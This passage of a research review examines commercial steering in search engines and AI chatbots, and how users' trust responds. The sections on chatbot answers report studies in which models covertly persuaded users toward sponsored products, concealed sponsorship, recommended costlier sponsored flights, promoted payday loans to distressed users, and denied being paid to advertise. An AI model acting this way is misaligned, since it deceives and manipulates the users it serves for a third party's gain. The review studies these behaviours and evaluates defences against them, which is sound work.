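The percentages in these experiments are easy to misread because they measure growth in the number of people choosing a candidate. If half of the voters already preferred that candidate, a 37% increase means that about 19% of all voters changed sides. In *Watching the watchers*, a critique published by AlgorithmWatch, Zweig objects that Epstein and Robertson describe their measure as the share of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway. Zweig calculates that each favored candidate in the Indian experiment gained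 only 2% to 4% of all participants. Epstein has also often quoted 80%, a figure that comes from moderate Republicans in the American experiment. Zweig points out that researchers who examine enough subgroups will find an extreme one by chance.

Epstein and Robertson estimated how close an election would have to be for rankings to decide it. If i is the share of voters with internet access, u the share of those who are undecided, and V the percentage increase from the experiments, the largest margin that a biased ranking could overturn is

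W = i × u × V

With 80% of voters online, 10% of them undecided and an increase of 25%, W is 2% of the vote. With the 10.6% from India instead of 25%, W falls below 1%. Zweig rejects the formula because V combines the effects of rankings that favor different candidates. But the formula holds in a two-way race if undecided voters start out evenly split and a ranking would help either candidate equally. Each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it.

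The formula's assumptions are a more serious problem. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* notes that the formula applies the same effect to every undecided voter, and that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. The participants answered again immediately after reading one set of pages, with no opposing campaign in between. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might last only hours, but reply that real voters could see biased results many times over several months. A later paper from Epstein's group, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can enlarge the shift.

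*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports a narrower effect. Participants saw search results in either the most or the least biased order, and the bias predicted changes of opinion only in trials where the participant clicked at least one link.

These experiments are good evidence that the order of search results can influence people who have no firm opinion and are reading about a subject for the first time, but weak evidence about how many votes a search company could move. Many purchases are closer to the experimental conditions than an election is, since a person choosing a vacuum cleaner may have no preference beforehand, search only once and buy the same day.

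### Advertisements, own services and unlabelled re-ranking

These experiments with an imitation search engine show what an unannounced change in ranking order could do. They are not evidence that any real company biases its rankings this way. Commercial interests can influence a real results page through at least three channels, which differ in what the user can see.

Labelled advertisements are the most visible way that search companies steer people. Users can see a label such as "Sponsored" beside or above a link, but usually not how much the advertiser paid or which unpaid result the advertisement displaced. In June 2013, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, told search companies in a letter that advertisements had become harder to tell from unpaid results. They recommended more noticeable shading or borders and clear text labels, and warned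 that failing to distinguish advertisements could count as deception.

Google soon replaced its shaded background with a small yellow "Ad" label. It made the label green in 2016 and plain black text by 2020, and began using the word "Sponsored" in 2022. In 2025 it grouped text ads under a single heading and let users hide them.

Ad labels inform only the users who recognise them. In *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017), Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues showed screenshots of Google results pages to a representative sample of 1,000 German users and asked them to distinguish the ads from the unpaid results. Few could do so reliably. A German-language article by the same group, *Advertisement identification on search engine result pages* (2019), reports that 1.3% of participants marked every area correctly. That is a strict standard, and some of Google's labels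 have since become plainer.

Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann (2017), in *Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?*, found that users who could not mark the advertisements correctly selected them significantly more often than those who could. Some of them probably mistook the advertisements for ordinary results. But these users may differ from others in further ways, so the finding does not prove that clearer labels would change what they choose.

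A search company can also steer people by giving its own maps, shopping or travel service a prominent place on the page. Users can often see the service's name and may know who owns it, but the page doesn't show whether the service was placed there on merit or which competitor it displaced. Researchers need audits to measure how much a company favors its own services.

In the third channel, unlabelled re-ranking, a company moves ordinary links up or down for commercial reasons. The results look normal to the user. Epstein and Robertson observe that the individual links are easy to perceive, but that "it is the pattern of rankings that people cannot see." As with the sponsored novel, the user never sees the impartial alternative.

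Website owners can also influence this unlabelled order by hiring search optimisation professionals to raise their pages. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson put North American companies' spending on reaching the top at more than $20 billion a year. Even if a search company never favoured anyone, users could not tell which links owed their position to such efforts.

### Whether trust follows impartiality

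People tend to consider search engines impartial. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey cited by Epstein and colleagues, 66% of American search engine users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025) cites findings that people often trust search engines more than social and traditional media.

Few studies seem to have directly tested whether people trust an impartial search engine more than a biased one, but some recent work suggests that users would struggle to tell them apart. The same 2025 study collected over 1.5 million results from Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek over three months to measure how often each returned polarizing material about LGBTIQ+ people. The choice of search engine affected what users would encounter more than their own opinions, language or location did, but someone who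 always uses the same search engine never sees this difference.

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes workshops in which participants discussed what mattered to them in search results and then tried a specially built search interface. Before using it, they treated the absence of commercial influence as a basic expectation, and one wanted results "not driven by marketing". Undetected manipulation was one of the themes the researchers drew from the discussions. The participants cared about impartiality but had assumed it with no way to check, so they could trust results too much even with the right standard in mind.

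Questionnaires cannot show whether an answer is biased, because they record only how impartial it seems. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, calculated trust from five ratings of each answer, including how biased it seemed. An answer with a well-hidden bias would score as well on that rating as an impartial one.

### AI summaries above the results

Since 2024, Google has placed AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links on many results pages. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced a summary. Users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16%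 of visits to pages without one.

These figures do not prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows summaries for particular kinds of questions. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the length and form of the question and for each person's habits. However, they collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what users saw in March. An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 paper by Epstein's group, participants spent less time on the search results and clicked on fewer of them when the page also gave a direct answer in a box. When the answer shared the bias of the results, Epstein and Li report, opinions and votes shifted further than with biased results alone.

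An AI summary can persuade users on the results page itself, whereas they generally have to open a page from a ranked list before its content can persuade them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people saw imitation results pages about debated health topics. Some pages had no summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms.

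The summaries moved participants' attitudes toward the stance the summaries took by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits did not. Placing the summary at the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. In several comparisons, participants who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded.

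Google also makes a separate selection of sources for its AI summaries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 popular queries to Google in March and April 2026. The websites cited in the summaries were more credible on average than those on the first page of results, but nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear on that page. A user who considered the ranking fair would therefore still not know how Google had chosen the summary's sources. Google continued to show advertisements on the same pages as the summaries.

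Few people follow the citations that might let them check this selection. The users whom Chapekis and colleagues studied clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations raised people's trust in AI search answers even when those links and citations were wrong or invented.

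## Steering inside chatbot answers, and who notices it

On a search results page, the search engine orders the links, website owners write the pages behind them, and advertisements have their own slots. A chatbot can do all of this in one answer, selecting products, describing them and arguing for one in words adapted to the user. Salvi and colleagues point out that people can scroll past a sponsored link or install an ad blocker. Neither defence works when a commercial interest shapes the wording of the answer, because there is no separate advertisement to skip or block.

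Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, argue that influence of this kind has to be defined by comparison. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the context of the conversation. The influence of a commercial intervention π is

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The first term is the probability that the chatbot recommends the product, or that the user selects it, when someone imposes the intervention. The second is the same probability without the intervention. A user who sees only one answer cannot work out the difference, but researchers who control the chatbot's instructions can.

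### What companies have deployed

The formats that companies have publicly documented are more cautious. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Qiu and Mei, who reviewed official documentation as of May 2026, the advertisements may appear below answers for eligible users of the Free and Go plans. OpenAI labels them, separates them visually from the answer and says they do not influence it. It sells them through an auction based partly on their relevance to the conversation, and personalised advertisements may also draw on past chats.

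Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers, with a short explanation of how they relate to the conversation. Google can show ads above or below its AI Overviews and, in some markets, inside the Overviews. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see elsewhere on its platforms. Perplexity says companies cannot pay to appear in its product listings, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

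Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product in which advertisers bid to insert sponsored content into the text of an answer. Researchers have designed such auctions, however, including one in which bids influence the answer almost word by word. The experiments described below therefore show what a company could do with a chatbot, not that any of these companies does it. A company's documentation can't settle whether it does, because users have no way to check the promise that advertisers don't influence answers.

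### An experiment with sponsored books

In 2024, Tobias Werner and colleagues reported experimental evidence that conversational AI could steer consumers without being detected. Salvi and colleagues describe the early experiments as limited to simple choices between two options or constrained laboratory settings. Their own study, run in January and February 2026, was closer to real shopping. The 2,012 participants, all American e-book readers, searched a catalogue of 5,495 titles and chose a book they expected to receive.

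The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions:

- **Search:** a conventional search engine put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten, without labelling them.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed books in sets of five, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- **Open persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. It had no instruction to hide this, but nobody told the participants about it.
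- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot had the same aim, but participants received a warning that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
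|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing without any steering would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. That 20% is the second term in Qiu and Mei's formula. Open persuasion raised the share of people picking a sponsored book by about 41 percentage points, while the result for search could be due to chance.

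Placement had much less effect here than in the experiments on search rankings. One likely reason is that readers have their own tastes and could judge the books by their descriptions, whereas most participants in the election experiments knew little about the candidates. Switching from search to a chatbot also made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and the researchers found no reliable differences among the models.

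### How the chatbot persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues used AI models to classify the persuasive techniques in the conversations. Under open persuasion, superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The chatbot also linked sponsored books to the participant's own tastes much more often. It gave the other books less attention, and its descriptions of them included caveats and warnings 55 points more often and flat, perfunctory wording 42 points more often.

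The techniques most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were those that made the alternatives less attractive. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot picked its techniques during the conversation, so people who invited more persuasion may also have been easier to persuade. But it may help explain why the steering was hard to see, since a reader who gets one lively description and four dull ones may conclude that the four books are dull.

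Demonstrably false claims were rare, and they appeared only 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in the others. Most of the persuasion contained nothing as easy to disprove as a fabricated reference. The researchers had also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which gave them less chance to compare the chatbot's descriptions with other sources.

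### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias. Those who reported bias then named the products they thought the system had favored. The accuracy score in the table is the share of these products that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias. Each condition's score is roughly the share of participants who reported bias multiplied by the share of the products they named that were sponsored. Under open persuasion, these shares were 22.3% and 80.1%, which gives 17.9%.

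The score is stricter than simply asking people about bias, because some report bias without having identified any. In the search condition, 11.7% reported bias, but only 24.4% of the products they named were sponsored, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. Most of them were probably suspicious of shopping sites in general.

We can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that people who noticed the steering named only sponsored books and that everyone else who reported bias guessed. On that assumption, about 17% of participants noticed open persuasion, 9% noticed concealed persuasion and fewer than 1% noticed the placement in search. These figures estimate the noticing rate, n in the earlier formula for the loss of trust. They are low even though the chatbot promoted books to everyone in the persuasion conditions.

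Concealment cut both the influence and the noticing by about half. The increase in sponsored choices fell from about 41 points to 21, and the accuracy score fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. Relative to its effect, concealed persuasion was therefore roughly as noticeable as open persuasion. The models became less conspicuous mostly by persuading less, for example by making fewer appeals to personal taste and describing the other books more fully. On this evidence, a company that wanted to avoid detection would have to give up some sales.

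Participants showed few signs of dissatisfaction. They rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral chatbot and the openly persuasive one, compared with 3.85 for search. They were also about equally confident in every condition that the book suited them. A company relying on satisfaction ratings would have seen no difference between the neutral chatbot and the one that steered most users to a sponsored product.

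### What people did when they found out

Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable differences among the conditions, so people the chatbot had persuaded valued their books about as much as the others. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again.

The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. The drop was small partly because nearly two-thirds of participants had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Under open persuasion, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them, or one in six, then exchanged it. Five others changed their minds in the opposite direction. The figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider.

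The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels and the warning. Salvi and colleagues suspect that these participants learned something from the debriefing that the labels hadn't shown them, since it described the study as one of manipulation by AI. That description may also have encouraged some of them to reject the book. The experiment measured how people valued a book after learning of the steering, not whether they would trust the chatbot again.

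The study covered one short session and one cheap kind of product, so the effect may differ in size for a laptop or a pension. It also chose sponsors at random, which could understate the effect, because a real advertiser would try to promote books to the readers most likely to want them. Repeated use could increase the effect or make people more suspicious.

### Advertisements that pass for advice

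A chatbot can also insert advertisements when the user isn't shopping. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed users' interests from their messages and worked relevant products into its answers. They told 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality, and asked them to use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw advertisements in answers marked with a "Sponsored" link in the corner. Half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest the older GPT-3.5.

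The advertising was heavy, with products appearing nearly eight times in an average conversation. Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of participants who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the participants whose advertisements were labelled did not notice the "Sponsored" link, and only four clicked it.

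Participants who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it more credible and helpful than those who used it without advertisements. Some mistook links to advertisers' websites for references, which recalls the earlier finding that links and citations, even wrong ones, raise people's trust in AI search answers. Participants who saw labelled advertisements rated GPT-4o lower on every measure than those who saw unlabelled ones. With only about 30 people in each group, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

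Tests of accuracy would not have revealed the advertising either. Tang and colleagues ran a smaller version of GPT-4o on six standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and reading, and its scores with and without the advertising instructions differed by less than three points on each. In a seventh test, however, GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades favored the version without advertisements in every category.

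Opinions changed when the survey turned to advertising. Participants called advertisements inside chatbot answers manipulative and intrusive, and 22 said the advertisements had reduced their trust. Some felt angry and tricked after noticing the disclosure. One participant used a chatbot to write a cover letter and found that it had inserted praise for Canva, a design service, in the applicant's voice. Another asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later wrote that it had lied.

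These reactions are weaker evidence of how people respond to discovering bias than they may appear. Most came only after the researchers began asking about products and advertising, which may have prompted some of the criticism. People who had seen no advertisements also objected to the idea. The study shows that many people disapprove of such advertising when they think about it, but not how many would have stopped trusting the chatbot if they had discovered the advertisements on their own.

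### Where readers prefer advertisements

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people to compare answers that were identical except for whether an advertisement came before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They used 258 conversations and collected 18,576 judgments, half on advertisements with a "Sponsored" label and half on the same advertisements without it.

They converted the judgments into a score for each of the four positions, with the scores adding up to 1. If readers had no preference, each position would score 0.25. The probability that a reader prefers position A to position B is A's score divided by the sum of A's and B's scores. This formula leaves out ties and the order in which readers saw the two versions.

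| Position of the advertisement | Overall preference, unlabelled | Overall preference, labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Readers preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer to one after it about 56% of the time (0.352 / (0.352 + 0.281) = 0.56). When the advertisement was labelled, they preferred it after the answer 59% of the time. OpenAI and Microsoft currently place their labelled advertisements after the answer, which is where readers like labelled ones best.

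Readers also tended to prefer positions where the advertisement was less visible. So a company that removed the labels and then adjusted its advertisements to please users could end up blending them into the answers without meaning to hide them. It would have a reason to keep them separate, though, because readers thought they would be more likely to click on an unlabelled advertisement after the answer than on one inside it. Ai and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between labelled and unlabelled versions, so their results do not show which people prefer.

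### Whether models comply with a sponsor's interests

The chatbots in these experiments promoted products because researchers had told them to. A model trained to help users might refuse such instructions or follow them only when the user loses nothing. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models, old and new, as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator writes and the user normally doesn't see, encouraged but did not require the model to favor certain airlines. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

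Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer ones, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models chose the sponsored flight 64% of the time when details in the request suggested a well-off user, and 49% of the time when they suggested a poorer one. Some models apparently considered what the user could afford, but a user's ability to pay more is a poor reason to recommend a worse deal.

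Wu and colleagues also tested how models responded to users who had already chosen an airline. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in about nine out of ten cases, and Grok did so every time. Models rarely lied about the flights, but they often left out information. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%, even though Claude had been among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight.

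The study interprets such behaviour using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A fabricated reference breaks the rule on truth. Most of the steering in these tests broke the other rules, by omitting a price or a sponsorship or by raising an option nobody had asked for. Users can sometimes check a false statement, but they have to know something is missing before they can look for it.

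### A short request that restores the cheaper choice

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. An AI model scored the replies, and the exact rates depend on the scoring method. For the same 1,000 replies, one AI judge put the rate at 47% and another at 71%.

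The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, telling the chatbot to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the downloadable models and to zero for OpenAI's, and this result barely depended on the judge. On GPT-4o, changing the operator's system prompt to tell the model to consider only the customer's interests was less effective, reducing sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%.

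The table may not have been the main reason. A different request, to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship, reduced the rate to 2.4% among the downloadable models. Both requests gave the chatbot a criterion that left little room to recommend the sponsor. When the researchers only asked it to act as an independent travel adviser, without saying what to look for, 20.1% of recommendations were still sponsored.

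This defence works better for flights than for novels, because a user can ask for prices and check them, but a table can't show how much a particular reader will enjoy a book. The user also has to think to ask, and someone who suspects nothing has little reason to.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In another test, the user described being in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. The downloadable models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers argue that a person in distress is in no position to compare offers, so better model training is the only remedy. But they did not test the protective requests in this case.

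The count is also uncertain because it came from a search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan," which would include replies that warned against them. The researchers inspected 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the figure by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish an error rate that low. Wu and colleagues reported a lower rate of 71% for GPT-5.1 in a similar test, which is still high for a product likely to harm the user.

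### Labels compared with disclosed intentions

Since most users won't think to protect themselves, regulators often turn to disclosure. The label and warning in the book experiment lowered sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A later experiment found a much stronger effect from disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and measured the participants' support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after.

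The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points among participants who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. The label gave participants almost no new information, because at least 98% of them in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. A third group saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order not to reveal its goal. In this group, support rose by only 6.3 points.

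People who read the instructions also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt less warmly toward the chatbot. They judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. But they did not become noticeably angrier, and the chatbot still changed their opinions.

It is unlikely that the label on the books worked equally well and the experiment was just too small to show it. Open persuasion had added about 41 points to the 20% expected by chance, so halving the effect would have required a fall of about 20 points. The largest fall in the range of plausible values that Salvi and colleagues report for the label is 15.2 points.

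The content of the disclosures probably explains part of the difference. The participants choosing books learned which products the chatbot would promote, but not how it would do so, for instance by making the other books sound dull. The card about the policy campaign described the method and revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose. The chatbot also sometimes undermined the label on the books by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

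The tasks also differed. Someone who distrusts an argument for a policy can keep their previous opinion, but someone choosing a book has to pick one, and discounting the praise for the sponsored title does not supply the praise missing from the others. A disclosure may therefore be better at protecting existing opinions than at helping people make new choices. Testing this would require giving shoppers the chatbot's full instructions, which neither experiment did.

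The warning banner on biased search rankings removed a little less than half of the shift in votes. Those participants also had to choose, but they could scroll down and read pages that supported the other side, while the people choosing books had only the chatbot's account of the alternatives.

Even a detailed disclosure might lose its effect as people got used to seeing it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent together with its method and its instruction to hide that intent, so they cannot tell which of the three mattered most. Their participants could rely on the card because the researchers had copied it from the real instructions, but a company would write its own. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

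## Why trust does not correct itself without feedback

Without reliable disclosure, users must learn from experience whether a chatbot deserves their trust. They learn little unless they get ground-truth feedback, meaning they later find out which answers were good. A student gets this feedback by looking up a reference, but someone who asked for a novel or for advice about a quarrel may never get it.

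### Five conversations with the same adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people can learn how good an AI adviser is, and whether they need feedback to do so. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. The questions had two possible answers each and were hard enough that people got only about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

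The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the last. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant in two and disagreed in the other two, so participants could not judge it by how often it shared their opinion. In the fifth, it always disagreed. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

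| Final question | Correct answers revealed | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Participant was confident, rightly or wrongly (GPT-5) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

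The third and fourth rows are the best evidence on feedback because they come from a single experiment that randomly assigned participants to receive it or not. Participants were 95% confident, on average, in their correct answer to the final question, and the adviser always argued against it. With feedback, 67% followed an adviser that had been right on all four earlier questions, and 21% followed one that had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

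The same pattern appeared when the adviser sent a one-line message naming an answer without arguing for it. With feedback, 25% followed the message if earlier ones had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So the adviser's skill at arguing cannot be the only reason people failed to learn.

This adviser had no sponsor and nothing to sell. False answers lower trust when people notice them, but this adviser's false answers did not reduce its influence when nobody pointed them out. The experiment changed only how visible the fault was, and that was enough to produce the difference. Because quiet mistakes also leave trust intact, a commercial motive is not needed to explain why quiet bias does. The experiment did not include a bias that people had noticed, so people may still mind a discovered bias more than a discovered mistake.

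The participants who received no feedback were all students at one American university, and nobody earned money for correct answers. Each student used the adviser for a single session. Feedback in the experiments was either immediate and authoritative or absent. Most real feedback falls somewhere between, as when an investment tip turns out badly a year later for reasons that may have nothing to do with the tip.

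### Doubting an answer without doubting the adviser

Students who received no feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the randomised experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Afterwards, students rated the always-wrong adviser as less persuasive and more deceptive than the always-right one, but they still followed its advice in the fifth conversation.

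Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the earlier formula for the expected loss of trust, noticing a fault and blaming the system are separate factors. Many students seem to have half-noticed the faults, but without confirmation they did not blame the adviser.

Even this limited resistance depended on prior knowledge. Across the four experiments, when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, the AI adviser was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When they were 50% confident, the truth had almost no advantage. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, which is when they are least able to resist a false answer.

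The adviser was also very influential from the start. In the last experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation, while other participants playing the adviser persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it through feedback, rather than gaining trust through experience.

Their results suggest that feedback can also increase trust. It lowered reliance on the bad adviser from 48% to 21%, but raised reliance on the good one from 38% to 67%. The good adviser gave a false answer to the final question in that experiment, so relying on it meant giving up a correct answer. A chatbot that is accurate about checkable facts could similarly build trust that makes its sponsored recommendations more persuasive. Epstein and Li proposed the same mechanism for search engines, where people learn from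 simple factual searches to trust the ranking.

Participants learned little about the adviser's motive from feedback about its accuracy. At the end of the first experiment, those whose adviser had always been wrong rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9.

The adviser's record contained better evidence than that. Each question had two possible answers, so an adviser that guessed would get four in a row wrong one time in 16, while one instructed to mislead would get them wrong every time. Four wrong answers therefore favored deception over guessing by 16 to 1. The true ratio is probably lower, because an honest adviser that shared common misconceptions would be wrong more often than one that guessed. Jones and colleagues warn that when a system's goals differ from its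 users' goals, as with a shopping assistant that steers them, users may mistake the signs of this for innocent errors.

### Earlier work on feedback and explanations

Much earlier research on trust in AI focused on explanations, on the theory that people will trust a system more if they can see how it reached its answer. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with feedback in two experiments with 1,511 participants, who predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would go on a second date.

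Participants made a first prediction from facts about the couple and the ratings the two had given each other. They then saw the prediction of an AI model, which was right about 79% of the time, and revised their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that influenced the model, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on the date. Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by how far participants moved toward the model's prediction:

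weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI prediction − first prediction)

A participant who starts at 30%, sees the AI predict 70% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Feedback increased the weight participants gave the model's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had smaller, inconsistent effects. Reliance increased overall because the model usually predicted better than the participants did. But when following the model had made a prediction worse, participants with feedback gave its next prediction less weight. Participants without feedback did not adjust in this way, since they could not know that the advice had made their prediction worse.

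Ahn and colleagues also found that feedback improved people's predictions much less than it increased their reliance. With feedback, the share of revisions that went beyond the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Participants may have read too much into single outcomes. A model that is right 79% of the time will be wrong for about one couple in five, so one failed prediction is weak evidence against it.

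### How much one answer tells a user

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to calculate how much a user should learn from one event. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant is unreliable, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that an unreliable assistant is 20 times as likely as a reliable one to fabricate a reference. If the student catches one fabrication, the likelihood ratio of 20 multiplies the odds to 20 to 9, and the suspicion rises from 10% to about 69%.

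Suppose a user suspects that an assistant favors sponsors. A neutral assistant names a sponsor's product in 20% of its answers, a slightly biased one in 26.8% and a strongly biased one in 61.2%. These illustrative rates come from the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where 20% was the share expected by chance, and 26.8% and 61.2% were the shares of participants who chose a sponsored book, not the shares of answers that named one.

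| What the user sees | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A fabricated reference | 20 | 69% |
| Slight tilt suspected, sponsor named | 0.268 / 0.20 = 1.34 | 13% |
| Slight tilt suspected, no sponsor named | 0.732 / 0.80 = 0.915 | 9% |
| Strong tilt suspected, sponsor named | 0.612 / 0.20 = 3.06 | 25% |
| Strong tilt suspected, no sponsor named | 0.388 / 0.80 = 0.485 | 5% |

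A user can combine many answers by multiplying their ratios or, equivalently, by adding the ratios' logarithms. If a tilted assistant names sponsors at a rate q, the average evidence from one of its answers is

q × ln(q / 0.20) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / 0.80)

The expected evidence per answer is 0.0134 for the slight tilt and 0.404 for the strong one. One fabrication provides ln 20, or about 3. To expect that much evidence, the user would need about 220 answers from the slightly tilted assistant but only about 7 from the strongly tilted one.

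The comparison is a little unfair, because a user may wait a long time for a fabrication. Suppose an unreliable assistant fabricates something in 2% of its answers and a reliable one in 0.1%. Each answer without a fabrication is slight evidence that the assistant is reliable. By the same method, a user would have to check about 73 answers to expect as much evidence as one fabrication provides. On these figures, a strong tilt toward sponsors should be easier to detect than a tendency to fabricate.

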